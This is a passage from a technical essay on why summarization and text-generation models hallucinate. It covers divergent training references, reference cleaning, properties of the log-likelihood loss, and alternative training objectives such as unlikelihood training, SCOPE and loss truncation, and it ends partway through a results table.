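The study by Maynez and colleagues is the best-known one to measure divergent references and model outputs side by side. It is now mainly of historical interest because the systems are tiny by current standards, but few later studies have had people carefully check both references and outputs in the same way.

The team drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and, for each one, took the BBC's own summary sentence and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. This strict rule probably makes the percentages too low.

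| Summaries from | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic additions | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
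| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |

More than three quarters of the journalists' summaries contained something the article did not support, and the systems' rates were within four percentage points of that, as the argument predicts. The rates matched less closely for individual types of unsupported content. All four systems made fewer extrinsic additions than the journalists did, which may be partly because the systems searched for likely sentences instead of sampling.

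Intrinsic errors, which misrepresent what the article says, appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' reference summaries and 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Some of the journalists' errors were harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary that says "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. If the systems had only imitated their references, their intrinsic error rate should have been about 7%. Divergent references can't account for the excess, which presumably comes from models that process the article badly.

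The systems differed most from the journalists in whether their additions were true. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check each unfaithful summary from the systems, but did not check the journalists' summaries, which were presumed true. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of the systems' unfaithful summaries were wrong, but their full results give a slightly lower figure for the best system. Unsupported content appeared in 73.1% of its summaries, and 7.8% of its summaries had unsupported content that was true, so about 89% of the unfaithful ones were false. For the other systems the figure was 93% to 97%. As with the drummers, the models had learned to add the kind of detail a journalist adds, but without the journalist's information.

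On these summaries, ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap with the journalist's summary) had a rank correlation of 0.20 with human judgments of faithfulness, against 0.43 for an entailment model's score. Using the entailment score to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article raised the share of faithful summaries from the best system's 26.9% to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9.

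### What happens after cleaning

Similar rates of unsupported content in references and outputs don't prove that one causes the other, since a hard task might produce errors in both. A better test is to remove that content from the references, retrain the model, and see whether its unsupported additions disappear.

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model to write reports from chest X-rays. They suspected that training on reports that mention earlier examinations teaches such a model to invent them. When they deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar", the model referred to earlier reports less often. It also got slightly better at recognizing nine kinds of finding in the images, improving from 78.7 to 79.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Deleting whole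 sentences can still lose information, because a sentence that compares two images may also be the only one that reports what is in the new image.

Rewriting can keep that information. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, used GPT-3 to rewrite the training reports without the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) gives the instructions for a later version that uses GPT-4. GPT-4 labels each line of a report according to whether none, part or all of it is a comparison, and rewrites the partial ones to keep only what concerns the current image. Radiologists helped write examples for 37 less obvious terms, such as "stable", which only implies a comparison.

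Most unsupported content has no such telltale words, and finding it takes an expert. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied the plain-language summaries that doctors write for patients leaving hospital. The source for each summary was the section of the patient's notes that described the hospital stay. Two final-year medical students spent about 30 hours each checking 100 of the doctors' summaries and marked 286 unsupported or wrong facts. The team removed or replaced all of them by hand and finetuned Llama 2 70B twice, once on the original summaries and once on the corrected ones.

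The model trained on the originals produced 2.60 unsupported or wrong facts per summary, close to the doctors' rate. In one example, it called a patient's pneumonia "mild" and told the patient to increase a diabetes drug to a dose that was not in the notes. The model trained on cleaned summaries produced 1.55 per summary. It omitted about as many key facts as the other model (3.73 against 3.77 per summary) but used more medical jargon.

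This is a large effect from 100 examples, but the evaluation covered only 20 patients, and the number of errors varied widely between them. If we treat the two sets of summaries as independent samples, the difference of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could explain a good part of it. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that because both models summarized the same patients. GPT-4, given five examples in its prompt instead of finetuning, made 0.70 errors per summary with original examples and 0.40 with cleaned ones. With no examples it made 0.45, so the original examples may have made its summaries slightly worse.

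Cleaning by hand is feasible for 100 summaries but not for a million sentences. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, trained a model to do it for accounts of hospital stays, where the source is all the notes from the patient's admission. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in the references appeared in those notes. The method has four steps:

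1. Match each reference sentence with up to five source sentences, and label it supported or unsupported. About 41% of sentences passed.
2. Damage the supported sentences, mainly by swapping in other medical terms, to make artificial unsupported ones.
3. Train a reviser to turn each damaged sentence back into the original, given the matching source sentences.
4. Run the reviser on the 595,000 sentences that are really unsupported, generate ten revisions of each, and keep the one with the best score.

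In the outputs of a summarization model trained on the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms were unsupported by the source. Dropping the worst references from the training set halved this share to 18.4%, but the summaries then covered slightly less of the supported content in the references. Training on revised references lowered it to between 3.8% and 5.6%, depending on how freely the reviser paraphrased, and improved coverage. These percentages probably overstate the benefit of revision, since the same kind of term matching decided which sentences to revise. In a small human check, one clinician rated summaries of 10 admissions. The average score for consistency with the source rose from 1.5 to 3.5 out of 5, while coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7, perhaps because the reviser works on one sentence at a time.

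Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, corrected the sources to match the references. Their data pairs short records about restaurants with descriptions by crowd workers. If the record listed a coffee shop as by the riverside but the worker wrote "city centre", a script changed the record to "city centre". With the corrected data, the error rate of a standard neural generator fell from 15.9% of facts to 1.0%. When the generator had an extra component that picked the most accurate of several outputs, the rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. A generator with a different design, which did badly on this dataset in either case, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%.

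Nearly all the errors in the restaurant descriptions were omissions. Correcting only the records whose descriptions omitted facts reduced the standard generator's error rate to 2.6%, while correcting only those whose descriptions added facts left it at 13.1%. The argument about divergent references therefore also applies to references that say less than the source, since a model trained on descriptions that skip facts will skip them too. Changing the source is an option only when it is a simple record that a script can rebuild, so no one could do this with a patient's chart.

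The results of these studies line up well with the prediction that a model's rate will be close to that of its references:

| Task | What counts as an error | References | Model trained on them | Model trained after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries | Summary with unsupported content | 76.9% | 73.1% to 79.3% | not tested |
| Patient summaries | Unsupported or wrong facts per summary | 2.86 | 2.60 | 1.55 |
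| Hospital stays | Medical terms without support | about 40% | 36.8% | 3.8% to 5.6% |
| Restaurants | Facts missing, added or wrong | 17.7% | 15.9% | 1.0% |

### Faithful references, unfaithful models

In the patient-summary study, training on references with all marked errors removed reduced the model's errors by only about 40%, to 1.55 per summary.

The same gap appears on a much larger scale in ToTTo, which Parikh and colleagues designed to have faithful references. For each automatically matched sentence, annotators marked the table cells that supported it, deleted unsupported phrases, replaced pronouns with names, and repaired the grammar. In one original sentence, an athlete won a German under-23 title over 100 metres and was then selected for the individual race and the relay at the 1995 World Championships. The table didn't include the German title or the selection, so the final version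 was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Deletion changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9, a rough indication of how much of the original text was unsupported.

The finished dataset has about 120,000 training examples. Human raters judged 93.6% of the references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from the two best models trained on them. One output said that Western Province had won a 1939 rugby match that it had lost 17–6. ToTTo has no comparison model trained on the uncorrected sentences, so it can't show how much the revision helped, but it does show that these models made many errors they could not have copied from their references. The models were small and from 2020, and a current model would very likely do better.

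A model can also learn to invent details from references that are entirely faithful. If every report in a training set contains revenue figures, every faithful summary can contain them too, and the model may learn to always include one. This might explain a result in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), which finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. The original model invented amounts of money in 5.4% of its summaries and the finetuned one in 82.5%. The problem was worst when the source contained no absolute amounts, and the same few figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", turned up in summaries of unrelated documents. To fix this, the training set would need sources without figures, paired with references that give none, because cleaning the existing references would not be enough.

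### References written by models

Developers now often have another model write the references. This removes one cause of divergence, because a model that sees only the source has no access to a patient record or a reporter's notebook. The model can still add information from its pretraining or make things up. Unsupported claims were the main weakness of the clinical-trial summaries in *Faithful by Design*, so those summaries would have made poor references without a check.

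Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied such a check in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They argue that the standard references are no longer worth training on, since earlier studies found that human reviewers generally prefer summaries from language models. They had four small open models summarize the training articles and conversations from XSum and two other datasets, and asked GPT-4o to mark any words inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o marked inconsistencies in 17% to 30% of the summaries from an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the dataset, and in 64% to 83% of those from a 1-billion-parameter model. On XSum the larger model's rate was 25%, far below the 76.9% that Maynez and colleagues found for the journalists' summaries, but human annotators and GPT-4o may well apply different standards.

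Summaries without any marked words then served as references. The most effective of the team's three methods also used the flawed summaries, training the model to give the marked words a lower probability. One of the three automatic measures again relied on GPT-4o, so part of the improvement could reflect that model's biases.

The quality of the references then depends on the checker. In 2024, Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 could locate only about a fifth of the unsupported passages that their annotators had marked in the doctors' summaries, and most of the passages it flagged were ones the annotators had not marked. Newer judges do much better on additions. Fox and colleagues gave eight judge designs pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50%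 to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. So a developer who filters references with a model judge can expect to catch many additions but few omissions, and the restaurant experiment suggests that the trained model will then omit facts too.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests a related technique, which rewrites references to match the model's existing knowledge instead of what a source supports.

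### When the extra content is true and wanted

Much of what these studies remove is correct and useful, so Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve a summary. Hegselmann and colleagues say that the additions in doctors' summaries usually aren't errors, because the doctor may know things that the notes omit or that changed just before the patient went home. *FactsR* (2025), which describes a system for drafting clinical notes, reports that clinicians' own notes scored 0.922 for grounding in the transcript, while notes that a model wrote directly from it scored 0.971, but few people would conclude that the clinicians' notes were worse. Readers also sometimes prefer a trained model's looser text to its references. When Dhingra and colleagues had people compare sentences about WikiBio tables, the best type of model scored higher than the references it had learned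 from.

The objection is right about the references, but it doesn't apply to a model trained on them, because the model learns to add details without having the information that made them correct. The doctor who writes a dose into a summary has seen the prescription. A model that has only the notes is still trained to predict a dose there, so when it writes a summary for a new patient, it has to guess the number.

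An unsupported fact in a reference matters less if the model could have learned it in pretraining, as it does many public facts, such as the year of a London mayoral election. In the BBC study, 11% of the unfaithful summaries from the pretrained transformer were true, compared with 6% for the same kind of network without pretraining. A current model would probably score far higher on well-known people and events. The case for leaving true additions in the references has therefore become stronger for those subjects, but not for facts that public text doesn't contain, such as a patient's blood pressure or a company's unpublished revenue.

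When people want the extra information, developers can often add it to the model's input instead of deleting it from the references. If the training input includes the earlier X-ray, a comparison with it no longer goes beyond the source. Hegselmann and colleagues released a version of their dataset whose sources include all the notes that precede the summary, which should support more of what the doctors wrote. Only the clinician knows some of the information, so FactsR leaves the clinician to add it at the end. The finished notes score 0.914 for groundedness, about the same as notes written by clinicians.

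## Why the loss does not tell serious errors from harmless ones

Models trained on ToTTo's corrected references still made errors that those references did not contain, so divergent references are only part of the explanation. The loss itself may be another part. To isolate the effect of the loss, we assume from here on that every reference is faithful to its source.

A news report says that a fire killed three people, and the reference reads "three people died". At the first word, two models each give "three" a probability of 0.6. Model A puts the remaining 0.4 on "3", and model B on "four". Both have a loss of 0.51 nats on that word. But if we sample the word, model A always gives the right death toll, while model B gets it wrong 40% of the time. The criticism that likelihood training does not distinguish made-up facts from poorly chosen synonyms goes back at least to OpenAI's 2020 paper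 "Learning to summarize from human feedback".

### What the log score leaves out

The two losses are equal because the log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference. How the model divides the remaining 0.4 has no effect on the loss. No other strictly proper scoring rule has this property.

Let f(q) be the penalty when a forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. If three outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected penalty for reporting q₁, q₂ and q₃ is

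$$p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(q_3)$$

For a strictly proper rule, the true probabilities minimize this sum. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave the sum unchanged, so

$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2)$$

Because this has to hold whatever the true probabilities are, x f′(x) is the same for every x, so f(x) must be −λ log x plus a constant. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the result for any finite set of more than two outcomes and credit it to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. The argument does not apply to two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

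*PRISM* (2026), a paper on making language models' outputs more varied, gives another way to see the tie. If C is the set of all correct answers and y is the one in the reference, the loss splits into two costs:

$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(C) - \log p(y \mid C)$$

The first part of the loss comes from probability placed outside C, the set of correct answers, and the second comes from probability placed on correct answers other than the one the writer chose. In the fire example, C contains "three" and "3". The first part is 0 for model A and 0.51 for model B, and the second is 0.51 for model A and 0 for model B. Training minimizes only the sum, which is 0.51 for both models.

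McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends locality with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7 but disagree about the die, and the coin lands heads. Amy gets a worse Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. That seems unfair, so the example is a good argument for locality in scoring forecasters. The argument is weaker for text generation, because the software samples from the forecast and can generate any output with nonzero probability, which someone may then read.

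However, giving up locality would not solve the problem. The Brier score, for example, depends on how a model distributes probability across tokens, not on what they mean. Models A and B also tie on this score, at 0.32 each. A model that spread its remaining 0.4 evenly over forty wrong numbers would score 0.16, which is better than model A, although model A is never wrong.

### Where training effort goes

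The gradient has the same limitation. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is +0.4 both for "3" in model A and for "four" in model B, so training pushes down the harmless alternative as hard as the false one. In *EMO*, Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) object that likelihood training treats all tokens other than the reference as equally incorrect. Strictly, this is true only of tokens to which the model assigns equal probability.

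Training can also concentrate on the wrong words. Suppose the model gives a stylistic word in the reference, such as "tragically", a probability of 0.2, and gives the death toll a probability of 0.8. Raising the stylistic word's probability to 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, though few readers would notice the improvement. Raising the death toll's probability to 0.95 cuts the chance of a wrong number from 20% to 5%, but lowers the loss by only 0.17 nats, about a quarter as much.

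A token's low probability is often a poor sign of error. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the example of "essentially", which may have a low probability only because "basically" and "roughly" would work equally well. This is one reason some methods weight tokens by the probability the model assigns them.

The loss also depends on how frequent an error is, because it is a sum over tokens. In *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important*, Choshen, Shifman and Abend (2022) asked native English speakers how much the mistakes in about 58,000 sentences bothered them, and estimated how much each type of mistake contributed. Errors with determiners (words such as "the") were extremely common but mostly not very important to readers, while some rarer errors bothered them a lot. Giving important errors more weight in training made the model better at correcting them, though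 not by a large margin. The study concerns grammar, but frequency and importance could easily differ for facts as well, since a summary may contain thirty function words and only one dose.

### Losses that use the meaning of tokens

One remedy is to give partial credit for tokens that mean the same as the reference. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replace the probability of the reference word with the total probability of a set of synonyms:

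$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t)$$

If the set T* contains "three" and "3", model A's loss falls to 0 and model B's stays at 0.51, so the two models no longer tie. Zhang and colleagues built such sets by taking a model's 100 most likely next tokens and keeping up to ten that another measure or model classified as synonyms. The resulting models matched human judgments of similarity better and did better on science questions, but no better on common-sense ones. The team did not test faithfulness. They also used synonym sets only for nouns, verbs and adjectives, about 24% of tokens, so number words like "three" were not covered.

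For numbers, researchers can measure how far off a wrong token is. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions of the Number Token Loss, which supplements the ordinary loss. The simpler version squares the difference between the correct number and the average of the model's predictions. But if the correct number is 3, this version does not penalize a model that puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4, because the average is 3. The other version avoids this problem by penalizing each wrong number according to its distance from the right one. Both are useful for estimation, but distance is a poor guide to faithfulness, because "4" and "40" are both unfaithful if the source says that three people died.

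Ren and colleagues add a loss term that covers the whole vocabulary. It penalizes the probability the model gives each token according to the distance between that token's vector and the reference token's vector in a pretrained model. Interchangeable tokens, such as "glad" and "happy", should be close together. But "three" and "four" also appear in very similar contexts, so they are probably close too, and the penalty for writing "four" instead of "three" would be too small to help much. The method made generated text more like human text, by an average of 6.2 points on a standard measure, but that is a different goal from making it faithful.

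### The objection from the optimum

Models A and B tie in NLL only on a single reference. Suppose that, across many writers, 60% write "three" and 40% write "3". Model A then has an expected loss of 0.67 nats, the lowest possible. Model B gives "3" no probability, so its expected loss is infinite. Even if it gave "3" a probability of 0.01 and "four" 0.39, its expected loss would be 2.15 nats. At the exact optimum, the model matches the whole distribution, so "four" has a probability of 0 and locality does no harm.

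In practice, finetuning does not reach the minimum expected loss, because models have limited capacity and most datasets have only one reference per source. A model therefore has to learn from other articles that "3" is an acceptable alternative to "three" and "four" is not. It matters how much of the remaining error is in style and how much is in substance. Suppose an article reports three deaths, and 75% of writers would use "three" and 25% would use "3". A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 uses digits too often, and its expected loss is about 0.05 nats above the minimum. A model that keeps the 3:1 ratio but puts 5% of its probability on "four" gets the death toll wrong one time in twenty, and its expected loss is also about 0.05 nats above the minimum.

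A similar problem arises in economic forecasting. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) considers loss functions that are all minimized by the same correct forecast. These losses rank forecasters in the same order if every forecaster has a correct model without estimation error and, of any two forecasters, one has all the information the other has. When those conditions fail, the ranking generally depends on the choice of loss.

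Language models also appear to be far enough from the optimum for the choice of loss to matter. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) finetuned LLaMA-7B on the same 52,000 examples with three losses that share an ideal minimum. On news summaries, the model trained with NLL scored 28.7 for single-word overlap with the reference, compared with 30.9 for one alternative and 32.2 for the other, the Brier score. In a translation experiment, finetuning with either alternative improved the translations while the log score became much worse. If the models had reached the shared minimum, the choice of loss would have made no difference. But these measures compare outputs with references, so they can't establish whether the models became more faithful.

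A direct test would compare how often models with equal loss on new references add unsupported content. If the rates varied widely, the loss would be a poor guide to faithfulness. Another useful test would train models on the same faithful references with and without a penalty for unfaithful alternatives, then repeat the comparison with more data and larger models. If the objection is right, the benefit of the penalty should shrink as models approach the optimum.

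### Training on unfaithful text

Standard SFT shows a model only good outputs. Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty for the probability given to chosen bad tokens:

$$-\log\left(1 - p(\text{bad token})\right)$$

If "four" is on the list of bad tokens, model B's loss rises by another 0.51 nats and model A's stays the same. According to *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2020), the original lists held repeated and very frequent words because the aim was to make text less repetitive. Later researchers applied the method to logical inconsistencies.

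Contrastive training teaches a model to distinguish good text from bad. CLIFF, a 2021 summarization method, creates additional good examples by translating reference summaries into another language and back. It creates bad examples by replacing names or other parts of a reference.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used similar swaps to train a program that corrects model-written summaries. Among 95 summaries that the program changed, the share that people judged faithful rose from 24% to 60%, but the share with intrinsic errors also rose, from 2% to 29%. One summary had said that Helmut Kohl died at the age of 87, which was not in the article, and the program changed his age to 39, a number from the article.

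Artificial errors are easy to create, but they often differ from the errors that models make. Huang and colleagues, citing work by Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett, add that the mix of errors varies between subjects, so a fixed set of swaps is unlikely to cover them all. For example, a model can learn to reject a swapped name and still overstate how certain the source is.

### SCOPE

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Scope*, get more realistic errors by using the model itself to write them. Their method needs no human labels or error detector:

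1. Split the training pairs into two halves and finetune a pretrained model on the first half with NLL.
2. For each source in the second half, generate an unfaithful text one token at a time. With probability α, take the next token from the original pretrained model, which sees the text so far but not the source. Otherwise take it from the finetuned model, which sees both.
3. Train the finetuned model to prefer each reference to the matching unfaithful text.

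If the finetuned model has written "three people died in", the pretrained model might add "a car crash" because that phrase often comes next. The finetuned model then has to continue from those words. The resulting text is fluent and mostly on topic, but some of its details come from general patterns in language instead of the source.

Step 3 uses the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

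Here y is the reference, y⁻ is the unfaithful text, π₀ is the model from step 1, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the comparison with π₀. The loss falls when the reference gains probability relative to the unfaithful text, so unlike NLL, it depends on a particular wrong alternative.

When α is too low, the unfaithful text is so close to what the model would write anyway that training lowers the probability of both texts, and the outputs become repetitive. When α is too high, the two texts are easy to tell apart and the model learns almost nothing. Duong and colleagues found that values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

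They compared SCOPE with standard finetuning on the full set of references. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B on five of their datasets. For tables and database facts, the score comes from an entailment model that checks for both omissions and additions. For summaries, it is AlignScore, another entailment measure. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Standard finetuning | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
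| ToTTo tables | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| WebNLG database facts | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| SAMSum chats | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| XSum news | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| PubMed articles | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 |

CLIFF made little difference, perhaps because it was designed for smaller models of another type. SCOPE also improved most results with two other models, though Llama 2 13B's score on restaurant descriptions fell from 93.4 to 91.6. Five people compared outputs for 125 ToTTo tables, judging only faithfulness. They preferred SCOPE for 50 tables and standard finetuning for 19, and called the other 56 a tie. The gap between 50 and 19 is too large to put down to chance.

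ToTTo is the most relevant of these tests because nearly all its references are faithful. Standard finetuning used the same references, so the improvement can't come from cleaner data. The improvement is consistent with the view that NLL penalizes unfaithful alternatives too weakly, but SCOPE also changes the training procedure in other ways, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The XSum result is more surprising because most of the preferred references contain unsupported content themselves. A plausible explanation is that the unfaithful texts depart from the source even more, so training the model to prefer the references still teaches it to rely on the source. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with those references, fell from 34.9 to 27.6.

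SCOPE does not check that the generated text is unfaithful. If the pretrained model supplies "3" where the reference has "three", step 3 trains the model against harmless wording, just as NLL does.

### Penalizing only the wrong words

Huang and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only the words that GPT-4o marked as inconsistent with the source in their 111,897 training summaries. Most of the text in a flawed summary is usually correct. In the flawed summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens. Penalizing the whole summary would therefore mostly penalize correct text.

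The baseline was ordinary SFT on the clean summaries. Huang and colleagues then tried three ways of adding the flawed ones, with a setting ε for how much weight they get:

- Gradient ascent reverses the sign of NLL on the marked tokens.
- Unlikelihood training uses the penalty −log(1 − p) on the marked tokens.
- Task vector negation finetunes one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds a share of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a share of the second's.

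The table gives their scores for consistency with the source on SAMSum chats, out of 5, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Clean summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

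In one chat, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he tells her to text him the address of the store. The baseline's summary said that Robert would help by providing the address. After unlikelihood training, the summary correctly said that he had asked for it.

Gradient ascent worked only with a weight of 0.01, and larger weights eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 0.7. The derivatives may explain the difference. If p is the probability of a marked token, gradient ascent pushes the token's logit down with strength 1 − p, so the push is strongest when the token is already very unlikely, and it never stops. Unlikelihood training pushes with strength p, which fades as the token becomes unlikely.

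This is a cleaner test than SCOPE's because the baseline learned from the same clean summaries and only the flawed ones were new. The modest gains suggest that the NLL baseline had left too much probability on unfaithful words. AlignScore, which does not rely on GPT-4o, also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training on the 8-billion-parameter model. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly fell, but Huang and colleagues discount it because it is an average of token probabilities.

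They did not compare their methods with DPO, so it is unclear whether marking individual words works better than SCOPE's comparison of whole texts. The marked errors also come from the models before this finetuning, so the penalty does not cover new kinds of error that the finetuning introduces.

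## Why the model must give probability to every reference, including bad ones

NLL only weakly discourages unfaithful outputs, even when every reference is faithful. When some references contain unsupported content, NLL also pushes the model toward unfaithful outputs, because the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any reference approaches zero. A model that can match the reference distribution exactly will reproduce the bad references as often as they occur. If a model can't match it exactly, the choice of loss affects which errors it makes.

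### Forward and reverse KL divergence

For a given source, let p(y) be the share of references that consist of the text y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. We can take the KL divergence between p and q in either order:

$$\text{Forward: } \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{Reverse: } \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Minimizing NLL minimizes the forward divergence, which weights each text by how often it occurs among the references. Suppose one unsupported summary makes up 10% of the references and the model gives it probability q. The summary then contributes −0.1 ln q to the expected loss, which is 0.23 nats when q is 0.1, 0.69 nats when q is 0.001 and 1.15 nats when q is 0.00001. This contribution grows without limit as q approaches 0.

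A text that never occurs among the references has a weight of zero, so giving it probability raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the references. This increase can be very small. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an excellent model. Every reference keeps at least 1% of the probability that the excellent model gave it, so the loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Over a 500-token reference, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, so the loss would be almost as low as the excellent model's.

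Reverse KL weights each text by how often the model produces it. It is infinite if the model gives any probability to a text that the references never contain, but leaving out a reference increases it only slightly. A model with a low reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate its probability on some of the references and give little to the rest. Calculating reverse KL requires p for texts that the model generates, and a dataset contains only samples from p. It is more practical in distillation, where a teacher model can provide the missing probabilities.

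### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the references for a source are the same faithful summary, F, and 10% are the same unsupported summary, U. The table compares two models with a model that copies the references exactly:

| Model | F | U | Nonsense | Expected NLL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the references | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | infinite | 0.4 |
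| Model 2 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

Model 2 is faithful in all but one of 100,000 outputs and model 1 in only half, yet model 1 has the lower NLL. Almost all of model 2's loss comes from U. The ranking depends on model 2 giving U an extremely low probability. If that probability were 0.001, model 2's loss would be 0.69 nats, and it would beat model 1. The two models tie when model 2 produces U about once in 5,000 outputs. So a model can make bad references rare without a terrible loss, but it can't give them zero probability.

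Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

Total variation (TV) also measures how easily someone could tell the model's outputs from the references. If a text is equally likely to come from either, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 70% for model 1 and 55% for model 2. Omitting U changes TV by at most 0.1, because U makes up only 10% of the references.

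Total variation does not measure faithfulness either. It is lowest for the exact copy, even though that model produces U 10% of the time. A model that gave F 0.9 and nonsense 0.1 would have the same total variation as model 2. Total variation penalizes a model only slightly for omitting a rare reference, good or bad, and this matters only if the model can't or doesn't fit the references exactly.

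### Loss truncation

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argued that this sensitivity to bad references was an important cause of hallucination. They checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines, against the article text and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline about a Microsoft software release ended with "Thursday", though the text gave no day. The model's loss averaged 34.3 on the headlines with new facts and 20.5 on the others, so about a third of the headlines produced nearly half of the total loss. Some of the gap may come from length, since the loss is a sum over tokens and an extra fact takes extra words.

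A few bad references can make a finetuned model much worse. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), which describes a summarization model pretrained for factuality, reports that finetuning on even a small number of nonfactual examples could cancel much of the benefit of that pretraining.

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy was to drop the examples with the highest loss. The user chooses the fraction c to drop, and training then has three steps:

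1. Train on all the data with ordinary NLL. Losses say little about quality at the start, and the model can learn fluent phrasing even from a bad reference.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and find the cutoff that separates the highest fraction c from the rest.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cutoff.

The theoretical case starts from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the square of the total variation is at most half the forward KL. That bound is useless if the model gives zero probability to any reference, because the KL is then infinite. Kang and Hashimoto proved a version that uses the distribution p_t left after removing a fraction c of the references:

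$$\text{TV}(p,q)^2 \le \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q) + 2c + c^2$$

In the worked example, removing U means setting c to 0.1. The new bound on total variation is then 0.46 for model 2 and 0.75 for model 1, so the order is correct, though both numbers are far above the true values of 0.1 and 0.4. In the Gigaword experiment, c was 0.6, which makes 2c + c² equal to 1.56. Total variation is never more than 1, so the bound is uninformative there. It can only be informative when c is below about 0.41. Dropping 60% of the headlines also discards many faithful ones, since about 35% need new facts.

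The method still worked fairly well in practice. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article:

| Headlines from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, keeping only likely outputs | 3.79 |
| Journalists (the references) | 3.63 |
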